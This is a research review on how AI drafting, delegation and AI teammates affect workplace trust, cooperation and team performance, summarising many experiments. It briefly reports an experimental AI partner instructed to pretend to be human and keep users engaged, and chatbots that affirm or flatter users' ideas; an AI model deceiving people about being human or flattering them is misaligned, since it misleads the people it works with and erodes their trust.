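The penalty may shrink as AI drafting becomes normal. Frequent AI users judge other users less harshly, both in Reif and colleagues' experiments and in Coman and Cardon's earlier study. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, the penalty was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, though it didn't disappear. But people who take up AI early probably approved of it to begin with, so those who start using it because their employers insist may not become more forgiving. *Inspired or entitled?*, a study of reactions to coworkers' AI-assisted performance, argues that once everyone uses AI, using it will reveal less about a person, and the quality of what they produce with it will matter more.

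The three impressions that Schilke and Reimann identified may not change together. AI-assisted work will seem typical once most people use AI, but a condolence message written with it in ten seconds may never seem committed or authentic.

The thank-you notes show how a shrinking penalty for labelled messages could be misleading. When a fifth of employees have AI, a reader is 83% sure that the sender of a note of unknown origin cares, but only 50% sure if the note is labelled as AI-written, a penalty of 33 points. When half of employees have AI, the unlabelled note leaves her 67% sure, and the penalty falls to 17 points. When everyone has AI, she is 50% sure in both cases, so there is no penalty. A researcher who repeated a labelling experiment as AI spread would find that the penalty had vanished, although thank-you notes no longer gave any evidence that the sender cares. To detect this,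 she would also have to track how much readers trust unlabelled messages.

Running the same experiment every year would be the best test. The closest thing so far is *Are you an AI?* (Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to search 75,777 WhatsApp conversations at a crisis helpline in India for clients who suspected they were talking to AI. The share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. Nearly all of these suspicions were probably mistaken, because the counsellors were human and the helpline did not allow them to use AI in live chats, though a few clients may have been reacting to automated messages at the start of a chat.

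The count includes only clients who voiced a suspicion, and clients in a crisis have more reason than office workers to care who is answering. But suspicion grew as AI became more familiar, and the counsellors they suspected weren't using it. Clients became suspicious when counsellors repeated themselves, replied impersonally or left questions unanswered, which busy colleagues also do. Cardon expects scepticism at work to grow as AI text becomes indistinguishable from a person's own writing.

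When counsellors assured suspicious clients that they were human, 82% of the clients became less suspicious or let the matter drop, compared with 48% when counsellors steered the conversation back to the client's problem. The counsellors chose how to respond, so some of this difference may be due to differences between the clients.

Colleagues can usually talk to each other, which is a better remedy than a written denial. Cardon thinks that people increasingly want conversations, including in person, where they can judge how warm a relationship is. In the invented example, a caring employee who says thank you face to face avoids the problem entirely, provided that an indifferent one would struggle to do so convincingly. Direct contact therefore becomes more valuable as written messages become weaker evidence, but it only helps colleagues who still have the chance to meet.

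## Whether people cooperate less in experiments when AI takes part

Whether people cooperate less depends mostly on what the AI does. They cooperate somewhat less when they know that AI is deciding for another person, and in one experiment they did so even when others were merely free to consult it. They cooperate at least as much with an AI partner they can talk to as with a person. When AI removes the need for people to deal with each other, they can stop taking turns altogether, but some simple bots and robots have helped groups of people to coordinate or talk more. Nearly all of these experiments involved strangers playing for small sums, and few looked at how people treated each other afterwards.

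### AI that decides for someone else

An AI delegate might split a budget or agree a price on someone's behalf. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to such delegates. In the main experiment, 2,905 people in the UK played five games online in pairs, and ChatGPT could decide for one player in each pair. That player still received the money, so treating the AI badly left a person with less.

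The games included the trust game, the prisoner's dilemma and three others. In the stag hunt, both players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone gets very little. In the coordination game, each player picks one of five planets, and both earn more if they pick the same one. In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of 10 units, and both get nothing if the other rejects it.

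| What participants did | When a person decided for the other side | When ChatGPT decided |
|---|---|---|
| Sent money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Returned to a partner who had trusted them (out of 6) | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picked the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Offered in the ultimatum game (out of 10) | 4.81 | 4.53 |

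All six differences are statistically significant, and the largest is the fall in trust. ChatGPT cooperated every time in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so its involvement raised average earnings in those games even though people cooperated less with it. Participants could not discover this because they saw no results between games.

When participants couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or the other person had decided, they behaved as they did towards a human. They expected others to use ChatGPT, and people did hand it 41% of the decisions. If participants had taken that likelihood into account, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma should have fallen by 41% of the 7-point drop, or about 3 points, which would be hard to detect in a single game. But a score combining all the games shows no sign of even a small fall. It was, if anything, slightly higher than towards known humans (0.71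 against 0.69). In the study of smart replies, however, people who suspected their partner of using AI felt less close to that partner. Knowing that anyone might be using AI seems to matter less than suspecting a particular person.

The drop for disclosed AI may partly come from the experiment's design. Participants who knew about the AI answered each question twice, once in case a human decided and once in case ChatGPT did, which suggests to people that their answers should differ. The drop might have been smaller if each participant had answered for only one case.

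Dvorak and colleagues also let some participants personalise ChatGPT by answering seven questions, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency. ChatGPT then made decisions as someone with those preferences would, but this didn't restore other people's cooperation. Experience with ChatGPT didn't significantly reduce the drop in cooperation either. However, the study used the January 2023 version, and people might react differently to a current assistant that has worked with a colleague for months.

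### Others who may ask AI

At work, people more often ask AI for advice than let it decide. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, studied how other people's use of AI for advice affects those who don't use it themselves. In April 2026 they recruited 241 people from the University of Bonn's participant pool to play in groups of four. Two of their three conditions matter most here. In one, 81 people learned that nobody in their group was allowed to use AI. In the other, 80 people were not allowed to use AI but learned that some of the others might be using it.

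In a public goods game where everyone had 20 tokens, contributions averaged 9.53 when nobody could use AI and 7.39 when others might use it, a fall of 22%. The groups then played a weakest-link game, and effort fell by 18%, from 12.62 hours to 10.4. Atella-Suri and Kube report these differences as 29% and 21% because they divide by the lower figures.

The weakest-link game resembles a joint report that can't go out until the slowest writer has finished. Each of four players has 20 imaginary hours and decides how many to put into a shared project. Each hour a player keeps earns her 1 coin. The project pays every player 1.6 coins for each hour that the lowest contributor put in. If all four put in 20 hours, each earns 32 coins, and if all put in nothing, each earns 20. But if three put in everything and one puts in nothing, the three earn nothing and the fourth earns 20.

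In this game, unlike in the public goods game, nobody can gain by doing less than the others, but small doubts about each colleague can lead the whole group to put in nothing. Suppose everyone chooses either 20 hours or none. A player who cares only about money should put in 20 hours only if the chance that all three others do the same is above 62.5%. If each of them is 90% likely to do so, that chance is 73%. If each is 85% likely, it is 61%, and the player should put in nothing.

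Such doubts probably explain much of the fall in effort. Participants expected the others to put in 9.41 hours if they might use AI, compared with 11.38 if they couldn't, which is nearly as large a fall as in their own effort. In the public goods game, they expected only slightly less from others who might use AI (7.28 tokens against 7.79). But they thought these others would regard a lower contribution as appropriate (6.61 tokens against 8.64), so they may have felt less obliged to give. They also felt less close to group members who might use AI (5.0 against 6.2 on an 11-point scale). However, participants answered these questions after making their choices, so they may have given some answers to justify those choices.

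The people who gave less were under a ban that didn't apply to everyone, so they may have given less because they resented the unfairness or feared being outwitted. An experiment could test this by telling people that others may ask a friend for advice while they may not. In the experiment with ChatGPT, every participant played both with and without AI support, and the mere possibility of AI had no effect. That fits the idea that the unequal rule caused some of the fall in Bonn, though the experiments differed in many other ways.

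The evidence is also statistically weak. The p-values are 0.042 for contributions and 0.031 for effort. Atella-Suri and Kube used one-sided tests for their predictions, so the fall in contributions would probably not be significant at the usual threshold in a two-sided test. They had predicted that fall, but they had also predicted that effort in the weakest-link game would rise, because they expected AI to advise people to aim for the best outcome for all.

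The advice AI would actually have given depends on the product. Atella-Suri and Kube asked two chatbots for advice on each game, 100 times each. In the public goods game, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing 95 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving everything 54 times and nothing 43 times. In the weakest-link game, ChatGPT recommended no effort 81 times and Gemini recommended full effort 95 times. If a company provided only one of these chatbots, employees could at least learn what advice their colleagues were getting.

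### AI as the partner

Yasseri and colleagues describe a recurrent "machine penalty" when the AI plays for itself: people often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial, and feel less guilty about exploiting it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment that varied both whether the partner was a human or a bot and what people were told about it, people cooperated more with bots than with humans, but this difference disappeared when they knew their partner was a bot.

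The drop in cooperation with AI seems to mostly disappear when people can talk to it. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 participants at two British university laboratories each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2 and the rest against each other. After every round there was an 80% chance of another. Participants who couldn't talk to the AI cooperated in 49% of rounds, while those who chatted with it once before each game cooperated in 84%. Chatting before every round raised this only to 85%.

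One conversation seems to have been enough because people learned from it how the AI was going to play anyway, and the AI then played that way, so they had little to sort out later. The AI cooperated on its first move in at least nine games out of ten, whether or not anyone had talked to it, and then mostly copied the participant's last move. Against such a partner, always cooperating earned about 150 points in an average game, while always defecting earned about 105. Yet about 40% of the participants who couldn't chat played as if they had decided always to defect.

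Two people who fall out mid-game may gain more from talking again. Anwar and Georgalos took their design from a study by Dvorak and Fehrler, in which human pairs cooperated more when they could talk before every round than when they could talk only once. But in that study, signals of what a player had done were wrong 10% of the time, which gave people more misunderstandings to clear up. A wider analysis of such experiments found no clear difference between talking once and talking throughout. Anwar and Georgalos included no human pairs who talked only once, so their experiment can't show whether people need more conversation with each other than with AI.

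One experiment compared AI and human partners when people could talk before every round. Participants cooperated about 8 points more with the AI, although the gap was on the edge of statistical significance and was no longer clear in the last three games. The most common strategy with a human seemed to be tit-for-tat, at 40%, while with the AI it seemed to be always cooperating, also at 40%. But defections were so rare that the data can't clearly separate these strategies, because someone who would retaliate looks the same as someone who wouldn't if their partner never defects.

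Another weakness is that the participants who chatted with the AI were in Lancaster, while those who couldn't chat and those who played each other were in Birmingham. Differences between students in the two cities are unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points, but they could explain a gap of 8.

People who cooperated with this AI may also not have been cooperating in the sense used here, because no other person appears to have gained from it. They may just have worked out how to earn the most from a predictable machine, which shows little about whether they would inconvenience themselves to help a colleague.

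Other experiments also found that an AI partner's behaviour strongly affects cooperation. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that people cooperated with fair AI agents about as much as with humans, but not with selfish or always generous agents. In *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) placed a bot in groups with three people for a repeated public goods game and labelled it either human or AI. They concluded that cooperation depended on the bot's behaviour, not its label.

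If AI partners are reliable, people may come to prefer them. In three experiments with 975 participants, Jiang (2025) let people choose between human partners and bots that were more generous than the humans. When participants knew which partners were bots, they chose bots less often at first, but as they learned what to expect, they came to choose bots more often than humans. Each time someone picked a bot, a person was left without a partner, so bots can displace people even if nobody dislikes people.

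### Help that removes the need to cooperate

AI can also help people individually while they still have to deal with each other. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, had pairs of strangers drive small robot cars over the internet. The cars started at opposite ends of a single-lane road, and the sooner a driver reached the other end, the more she earned, up to $1.50 a round. To avoid a crash, at least one driver had to leave the road, which cut that car's speed by 75%. Each pair played ten rounds.

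In what economists call the chicken game, two drivers each choose whether to drive straight on or give way. Suppose driving straight on is worth 10 if the other car gives way, giving way is worth 6, and a crash is worth nothing. Two drivers who take turns giving way earn 8 each on average. If both cars have automatic steering that swerves at the last moment and lowers each driver's payoff by only 1, both can drive straight on and earn 9 each, so neither has any reason to give way to the other.

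The drivers behaved much as this example predicts. Half of the pairs could send each other two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" Among these pairs, drivers took turns in 24.7% of rounds with manual driving and 32.0% with automatic braking, which stopped the cars but left the drivers to decide who would give way. With automatic steering, nobody took turns, and the share who sent a message fell to 15.3%, from 42.3% with manual driving.

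Among pairs who could send messages, average earnings rose from about 56 cents a round with manual driving to 65 cents with automatic steering. But the drivers were no more satisfied with each other. They became more satisfied with a partner when that partner gave way. If colleagues respond similarly, a firm's work could speed up while its employees lose chances to do things that make them like each other.

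Money can't fully explain why drivers rarely took turns. A fourth version of the cars combined automatic braking with a slow automatic swerve that cost drivers more than giving way, so taking turns paid best again. Drivers still took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, even when they could send messages. Shirado and colleagues suggest that people stop seeing the situation as a problem they share. A follow-up with 120 pairs, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), found that automatic steering also prevented turn-taking when the cars and road were virtual.

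An office assistant could work like either system. If two colleagues book the same room, it might warn them and let them settle it, as automatic braking does. Or it might quietly move one of them to another room, as the steering system does, which is quicker but means that neither does the other a favour. The experiment gives the clearest support so far for the claim that people do fewer favours when they need each other less, although the steering system was far simpler than a language model and taking turns on a road is not the same as trust.

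### Bots that help people deal with each other

Some of the same researchers have found machines that do the opposite. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments*, asked 4,000 people in 230 networks to solve a puzzle in which everyone needs a different colour from their neighbours. Groups often get stuck because each person's choice makes sense given their neighbours' colours, but the puzzle can't be solved unless someone changes. Adding three bots to the centre of the network, where they sometimes chose colours at random, cut the median solution time by 55.6%. The bots made the puzzle easier for the people next to them and also changed how people played with each other.

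*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) reports a later experiment in which 1,024 people played a public goods game in 64 networks. Cooperation in such games usually declines over time, but here bots intervened in players' choices of whom to stay connected to, and cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% by the end. These bots changed who played with whom, but players still decided for themselves whether to cooperate.

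A robot that admits to weakness can also lead people to talk more with each other. *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 153 people, in groups of three, built railway routes on tablets with a small humanoid robot. If one member failed, the whole group failed the round. After each of the 30 rounds, depending on the group, the robot made a vulnerable remark, such as a personal story or a joke, made a neutral remark about the task, or stayed silent. People with the vulnerable robot talked for an average of 254 seconds during the game, compared with 124 for the neutral robot and 120 for the silent one. Most of the extra talk was with the other people in the group, and they increasingly responded to each other as the game went on.

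But support from a robot can replace support from people. In *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members*, two people who formed an ingroup worked with an outsider and a robot. When the robot supported the outsider, the outsider spoke more, but the other two gave fewer small verbal signs that they were listening. Judging the robot only by how much the outsider spoke would miss that the outsider might leave the meeting less connected to the other two.

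The random bots made the group's problem easier to solve without solving it, and the vulnerable robot gave people something to respond to. But the supportive robot did part of what teammates would otherwise have done for each other. Random mistakes would still be a bad feature in a work assistant, because an error such as a wrong budget code would annoy people more than it would help them coordinate.

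### Whether it carries over to other people

For working relationships, the most important question is whether dealing with AI changes how people later treat each other. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) is the largest test of this. Its two experiments had 4,171 participants, who each made about 20 decisions and were told whether they were dealing with a bot or a human. Dealing with bots affected how participants later dealt with humans.

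Such carry-over isn't necessarily harmful. People who meet cooperative human partners tend to cooperate more with new ones. If a cooperative AI has the same effect, playing with GPT-5.2 might make people slightly more generous to the next person they meet. But if people get used to exploiting machines without guilt, they might do the same to their colleagues. Anwar and Georgalos didn't test this, though they could have done so simply by having participants play a human after the AI.

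Shirado and colleagues instead tested whether the effect persists between the same two people. In an extra experiment, 15 pairs drove with automatic steering for five rounds and without it for the next five. After it was switched off, they gave way no more often than the researchers estimated they would have with it on. For another 15 pairs, the steering came on halfway through, and they quickly began giving way less often.

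The first result could mean that the steering had taught drivers to be selfish. A less worrying possibility is that these pairs, which had never begun to take turns, needed more than five rounds to start. With only 15 pairs, the experiment could also have missed a partial recovery. Similarly, a new employee who asks only AI for her first few months may pick up a habit of not asking colleagues, or she may have no relationships to fall back on when the AI can't help. Taking the AI away would not immediately fix either problem.

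For conversational AI, the evidence is weaker still. Yasseri and colleagues discuss "norm leakage", a proposal by Gu and colleagues that habits from talking to chatbots carry over into conversations with people, particularly if the chatbots flatter their users. The proposal doesn't establish how long such effects last or how common they are. Yasseri and colleagues also distinguish carry-over from a new social norm, which needs shared expectations as well as individual habits. An employee's habit of being as brusque with colleagues as she is with a chatbot would become a norm only when her colleagues expect brusqueness from each other. Detecting that change would take a study of the same teams over months or years.

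### Strangers and colleagues

The players in these experiments had little at stake. In Bonn a token was worth 10 cents, so the fall in contributions amounted to about 21 cents per person. An engineer who spends an hour helping a colleague gives up far more than that, but she may also benefit far more, because he can return the favour or recommend her. If she refuses, he can tell others that she was unhelpful.

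Disclosing AI use should reduce cooperation less when people expect to deal with each other again, because someone who cheats may lose her partner's cooperation later. With the payoffs that Dvorak and colleagues used in the prisoner's dilemma, a player who expected at least two more rounds would do better by cooperating. That holds whether a person or an AI makes the other side's decisions, as long as cheating has the same consequences. The participants in their experiment never met again, so they could act on a vague distrust of AI without losing later cooperation.

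Colleagues also know more about each other than participants in an experiment do. Someone who has watched an analyst finish her share of every report for three years doesn't have to guess what she will do now that she may consult AI. The Bonn results therefore probably apply better to newly formed project teams, or to departments that rarely deal with each other, than to close teams.

But the drivers with automatic steering knew they would face the same partner for ten rounds, and they still stopped giving way because they no longer needed to. Colleagues have more chances to cooperate than two drivers on one road, so many would remain if AI removed a few. The driving result is most worrying for people who deal with each other only over small problems that AI now solves, such as a marketing manager who knows a designer only from sometimes asking for a logo.

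## Whether teams that work with AI talk less and perform worse

Teams that work with AI don't generally perform worse, at least on short tasks that suit the AI. Two large experiments compared people with and without a language model. Those with one made more advertisements each in one experiment and developed better product ideas in the other. Performance did fall for a few minutes in a third experiment, where the AI was a video-game character that couldn't talk. The effect on conversation is less clear. When researchers counted messages, people sent more to an AI partner than to a human one, but a smaller share of those messages were social.

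Whether that smaller share matters depends on whether social talk only takes time away from work or also saves time later, for example when someone who knows her colleagues well admits a mistake before it spreads. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, accept that social talk builds psychological safety, a shared belief that it is safe to take risks such as admitting errors, but point out that it also uses up time and attention. An AI partner doesn't take offence or need encouragement, so people could in principle skip social talk with it.

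### Messages in a 40-minute job

In October 2024, Ju and Aral randomly assigned each participant a human or an AI partner. Their analysis covered 2,234 people, 1,258 of whom worked with AI. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report in a shared online workspace, where both partners could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images. The AI, based on GPT-4o, could do everything a person could except submit an advertisement. The pairs made 11,024 advertisements.

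People with an AI partner made 50% more advertisements each than people with a human partner, but human pairs made more in total, about 7.6 compared with 5.8 for a person and an AI. Nobody worked alone, so the experiment can't show whether the AI increased output. Human pairs were also at a disadvantage because both people had to confirm each advertisement before submitting it.

Independent raters scored the text from pairs with AI 0.33 points higher on a seven-point scale, and their images 0.13 points lower. The text also varied less from pair to pair. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social media platform X, where those from pairs with and without AI did about equally well.

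Ju and Aral report that people sent 62% more messages when their partner was an AI rather than a human. The task-oriented share of their messages rose by 25%, from about 36% to 45%, while the interpersonal share fell by 18%, from 58% to 47%. Because people sent more messages overall, the number of interpersonal messages still rose by roughly a third.

This is surprising if an AI partner needs no social attention. The AI's instructions may partly explain it. They were to pretend to be human, ask questions, keep the user engaged and consult the user before doing anything. An AI that quietly did the work would probably have received fewer messages of every kind. The interpersonal category was also broad. Ju and Aral used a second language model to sort the messages one at a time, and it could count a complaint about the task as emotional, and so as interpersonal.

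The human pairs may not have talked as colleagues would, either. Ju and Aral didn't tell participants what kind of partner they had. Afterwards, 94.5% of people with an AI partner identified it correctly, but only 57.6% of people with a human partner did. The second figure is low partly because anyone who chose the middle of the scale counted as believing the partner was an AI. Still, many people in human pairs were at least unsure whether they were chatting with a machine, which probably made them less sociable.

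### Overhead or investment

In pairs with AI, raters scored the advertisement text about 0.04 points lower on the seven-point scale when a person's share of interpersonal messages was 10 percentage points higher. In human pairs, the same difference was associated with about 0.4 more advertisements and no clear change in quality, so social talk seemed to help them even in a job that lasted 40 minutes.

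Neither pattern shows that the talk affected performance, as Ju and Aral acknowledge. Someone who can't get a decent picture from the AI may send it frustrated messages, in which case the bad advertisement explains the emotional talk. Two people who get on well may joke more and also work faster.

Even if social talk did slow people down, a 40-minute job among strangers couldn't show what that talk is worth over months. Suppose two people spend 4 minutes getting to know each other and then save 1 minute in every session, including the first, because they understand each other more quickly. They would be 3 minutes behind after the first session, and a one-session experiment would measure only that loss. If they met weekly, they would break even in the fourth week and be 9 minutes ahead after 13 weeks.

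The larger benefits of social talk are probably rarer and harder to measure in minutes. Perhaps once a year, an engineer who trusts a colleague might tell him about a fault she would otherwise have hidden, and save the team a week's work. The strangers in the experiment had little to hide from each other and no reason to expect to meet again, and the $100 prizes rewarded only their advertisements. The experiment therefore included the time spent on social talk but almost none of the situations in which it might help.

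This doesn't prove that such talk helps. Some teams chat for years and still hide their mistakes. To find out, researchers would need to follow established teams with and without AI for several months and record how soon people report errors and how much they produce.

### A day at Procter & Gamble

Between May and July 2024, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment at Procter & Gamble that came closer to real teamwork. Each of the 791 professionals who took part spent a day developing an idea, such as a new product or package, for their own part of the business. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one commercial specialist and one research and development specialist, who worked together online. Experts then rated the proposals without knowing who had made them or how.

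The table compares the four groups. The figures are differences, in standard deviations, from people who worked alone without AI, except for the share of proposals in the top 10%.

| Who did the work | Quality of the proposal | Share of proposals in the top 10% | Change in positive feelings | Change in negative feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 0 | 5.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Two people without AI | +0.24 | 9.5% | +0.27 | +0.14 |
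| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% | +0.46 | −0.23 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% | +0.64 | −0.24 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Using AI raised scores by 0.37 standard deviations, or about 9.6% on the experts' scale, while adding a colleague raised them by about 6.3%.

Comparing pairs with AI to individuals with AI is a better way to judge what a colleague still contributes. A second person raised the quality of the average proposal by 0.24 standard deviations without AI, but by only 0.02 with it. Taken literally, the second figure means that a colleague adds almost nothing once everyone has AI, but the estimate is imprecise. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the true difference between pairs and individuals with AI between −0.20 and +0.24, so a colleague might be just as useful with AI as without it.

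Having a colleague seems to have mattered more for the very best proposals. Pairs with AI were about twice as likely as individuals with AI to reach the top 10%, although the difference was on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.06). But two people with AI who worked separately would submit two proposals, and the chance that at least one reached the top 10% would be about 15%, roughly the same as for a pair. To find an excellent idea, the company might do equally well by having them work separately, provided it could tell which proposal was better.

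People chose better among their ideas without AI. Each individual or pair wrote down five ideas, then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. Random choice would have succeeded 20% of the time. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI tends to affirm people's ideas, whereas human teammates disagree with each other. This supports Kelly Monahan's worry that chatbots tell people what they want to hear.

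But the pairs with AI also included a human teammate, and they chose no better than individuals with AI. Perhaps the partners argued less because both were reading the AI's answers, or perhaps the AI's ideas were harder to rank. The researchers transcribed the pairs' conversations, so comparing how often partners disagreed could help settle this. The paper's main results cover the proposals and people's feelings, not how much the pairs talked.

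Pairs without AI tended to submit either a clearly technical proposal or a clearly commercial one, probably because one specialist dominated. Proposals from pairs with AI were spread more evenly between the two extremes. AI may have helped the less dominant partner in some pairs to contribute more, which would be an improvement in teamwork. But AI wrote more than three quarters of the sentences in many of the proposals, so the balance may have come from the AI, and the quieter partner may have contributed no more than they would have without it.

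People who worked with AI also felt better at the end of the day. Before and after the task, the researchers asked participants about positive feelings (enthusiasm, energy and excitement) and negative ones (anxiety, frustration and distress). Pairs with AI reported the largest rise in positive feelings, which is evidence against the idea that AI makes working with a colleague less enjoyable. However, participants had signed up to learn about AI, so those who didn't get it may have lost some enthusiasm during the day.

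None of these questions was about the partner. A researcher might finish the day excited about her proposal and never contact her commercial colleague again. Measuring ties would have required asking partners whether they trusted each other, or checking whether they were still in touch a few months later. Most of the partners barely knew each other beforehand, and a day online gave them little time to get acquainted. The AI has also changed since 2024. Better models would probably improve the proposals, but they could make a human partner either less necessary or more useful as a critic.

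### A teammate that can't talk

*Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025) found that replacing a person with an AI made teams perform worse, even though the AI outperformed people at the task. *When AI Teammates Come On Board* (2024), a Harvard Business Review interview with Bruce Kogut, describes the experiment. Teams of two played one-minute rounds of a video game in which they collected ingredients for a recipe. Two teams at a time formed a "firm" and shared a screen, so all four players had to avoid bumping into each other.

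The 110 teams played 12 rounds. After the sixth, the game's built-in AI replaced one member of some teams. In individual play, this AI had collected an average of 7.5 ingredients a round, compared with 6.4 for people, and only 3% of people had beaten it. But teams with the AI collected 8% fewer ingredients in the seventh round than teams whose members hadn't changed. The gap halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the final round.

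The teams next to them also did worse in that first round, although they had kept both their players. These neighbours accounted for half of their firms' loss, which a company that measured only the team with the AI would have missed. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance Challenges and Insights* explains that people became worse at anticipating each other's movements, and so bumped into each other more often.

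Some of the loss might have come from breaking up a practised team, which adding a new human player would also do. The experiment added new human players to some firms, according to a summary of an earlier version of *Super Mario Meets AI*. Kogut says in the interview that the disruption spread to the neighbouring team only when the newcomer was an AI.

Teams with low or medium skill suffered most. The best players' teams collected slightly more ingredients after an AI joined them. Columbia Business School suggests that the AI fitted more easily into the skilled teams' routines. Skilled players may also have had attention to spare for watching the AI, while weaker players were busy with their own part of the task. Kogut advises companies to start by pairing AI with their most skilled workers, but skill at a video game is a rough guide to who those workers are.

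The AI also reduced trust, motivation and effort. In surveys, 84% of players preferred a human teammate, even though the whole team earned a bonus if it did well. Players were suspicious of the AI at the start and more so after playing with it. After six rounds, performance had recovered but trust apparently had not, so a company that tracked only output would have thought the problem was solved.

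These results look very different from the excitement at Procter & Gamble, perhaps mainly because the professionals there worked with their AI by talking to it. The game's AI couldn't agree with its teammate on who would fetch which ingredient. In Anwar and Georgalos's prisoner's dilemmas, a single chat with the AI raised cooperation sharply. The game also took away a teammate, while the professionals who worked in pairs kept theirs. The closest office equivalent of the game's AI may be software that acts on shared work without explanation, such as a system that reassigns a team's tasks overnight, so that people have to find out each morning what their colleagues will be doing.

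### How a team could learn faster and then decline

The drop in the video game was immediate and faded within minutes. Over several years, a team might instead improve at first and then decline. Anderson, Figge and Lewis (2025), in *AI-human learning systems*, examined this possibility with a computer simulation based on earlier work with software engineering teams. The simulation tracks individuals' knowledge, the team's collective knowledge and the AI's knowledge over five years. *AI: Not Always a Team Player*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports the main results.

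At first, AI raises both individual and collective learning, and the team's productivity climbs to 12.5 times its starting level. Productivity begins to fall after six months, and three years later it is only three times the starting level, about 75% below the peak.

The cause is a loss of shared knowledge. AI helps each person get better at her own job, so people specialise more, find it harder to explain their work to each other, and learn less as a group. Meanwhile the team keeps forgetting, as teams do when plans change or nobody mentions a decision again. In the simulation, forgetting overtakes collective learning after five weeks. Productivity keeps rising for months after that, presumably because individuals still improve fast enough to make up for it. Eventually the lack of shared knowledge slows individual learning too.

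A simpler example shows which assumptions matter. Suppose a team has 100 units of shared knowledge and an output of 100. Each week it forgets a tenth of its shared knowledge and regains 10 units by talking, so the total stays at 100. AI then doubles the output from any given amount of shared knowledge, so output rises to 200. But if members now talk less and regain only 6 units a week, their shared knowledge shrinks towards 60. Output falls to about 148 after ten weeks and ends up near 120.

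The reversal happens only if the team forgets some of what it knows and AI reduces what people learn from each other. If AI didn't reduce what the team regained by talking, output would stay at 200. If the team never forgot anything, its shared knowledge would keep growing, only more slowly than before. Output falls further when people learn less from each other. If the team regained only 4 units a week, output would end up near 80, lower than before it had AI.

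In the published simulation, the team ends up three times as productive as it started, so the decline doesn't by itself mean that using AI was a mistake. The right comparison is with what the same team would have achieved in three years without AI, because it would have gained experience in that time too. But a manager who judged the tool after six months would expect far too much from it.

The simulation assumes that AI makes people more specialised, which is open to question. At Procter & Gamble, AI made proposals less specialised, with technical and commercial staff suggesting similar mixtures of ideas. But if staff with broader knowledge talk to other departments less, they will miss what those departments have recently decided, which a general-purpose AI wouldn't know. The simulation could therefore be right about the result even if it is wrong about why staff talk less.

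Anderson thinks teams may need more meetings, or could occasionally rotate duties, so that people don't become confined to their specialities. Both remedies would use some of the time that AI saves. In the simple example, a team that went back to regaining 10 units a week would return to an output of 200, minus the output lost to extra talking. This is the investment argument again, except that the talk that helps later is about the work. A team could maintain its shared knowledge with well-run project meetings and very little small talk, unless people also need small talk to speak openly in those meetings.

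### From building together to reviewing

Few studies have followed real teams long enough to check such a model. *Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity* (Tomaz, Guenes and colleagues, 2026) followed 21 software developers on three projects at a large consulting firm for about 13 months, from October 2023 to November 2024. Agile teams work in short cycles called sprints, which lasted two or three weeks here. The researchers compared sprints before and after the developers received GitHub Copilot, which suggests code, and an internal chatbot.

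The developers reported spending less time writing code together and more time reviewing and combining each other's work. Tomaz and colleagues call this a move "from shared construction to shared evaluation", and conclude that AI changed collaboration without reducing it. If so, a count of conversations might show no change even though people were talking about different things.

The evidence for this shift is thin. It comes from developers' comments, and the regular surveys covered satisfaction, speed and output but not collaboration. Nobody counted conversations before and after. The study's training workshops and channel for sharing prompts also gave people new reasons to talk. Some of the continued collaboration may have been about the new tools, and could fade once everyone knew how to use them.

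The evidence on performance is mixed. On the one project whose team stayed the same, developers completed 59% more story points, the units in which agile teams estimate the size of tasks. The number of lines of code they committed didn't change significantly. But the number of story points they planned rose much faster, from 447 to 1,155, so the share they completed fell from 63% to 39%. Teams set these estimates themselves, and developers who know their employer is testing a new tool may overestimate the size of tasks. The study had no comparison group without AI, so growing experience could also explain part of the rise. The researchers saw no sign of the decline that Anderson and colleagues predict after six months, but they followed each team for only about four or five months after it began using the tools.

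If the shift to reviewing is real, it could help or harm working relationships. Two developers who write code together see each other hesitate, try things and change their minds. A reviewer usually sees only the finished code, which her colleague may have generated with AI and be unable to fully explain. She learns less about how he thinks, and most of what she tells him is criticism.

On the other hand, reviewing keeps people informed about each other's work, which the simulated team was not, and draws on colleagues' judgement. At Procter & Gamble, AI improved the ideas that people produced, but pairs without AI were better at telling which idea was best. A team could therefore gain by letting AI write the first version and spending the saved time arguing about it. This depends on reviewers reading the code themselves, because a team whose reviewers only pass on an AI's comments will share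 little knowledge of the code.

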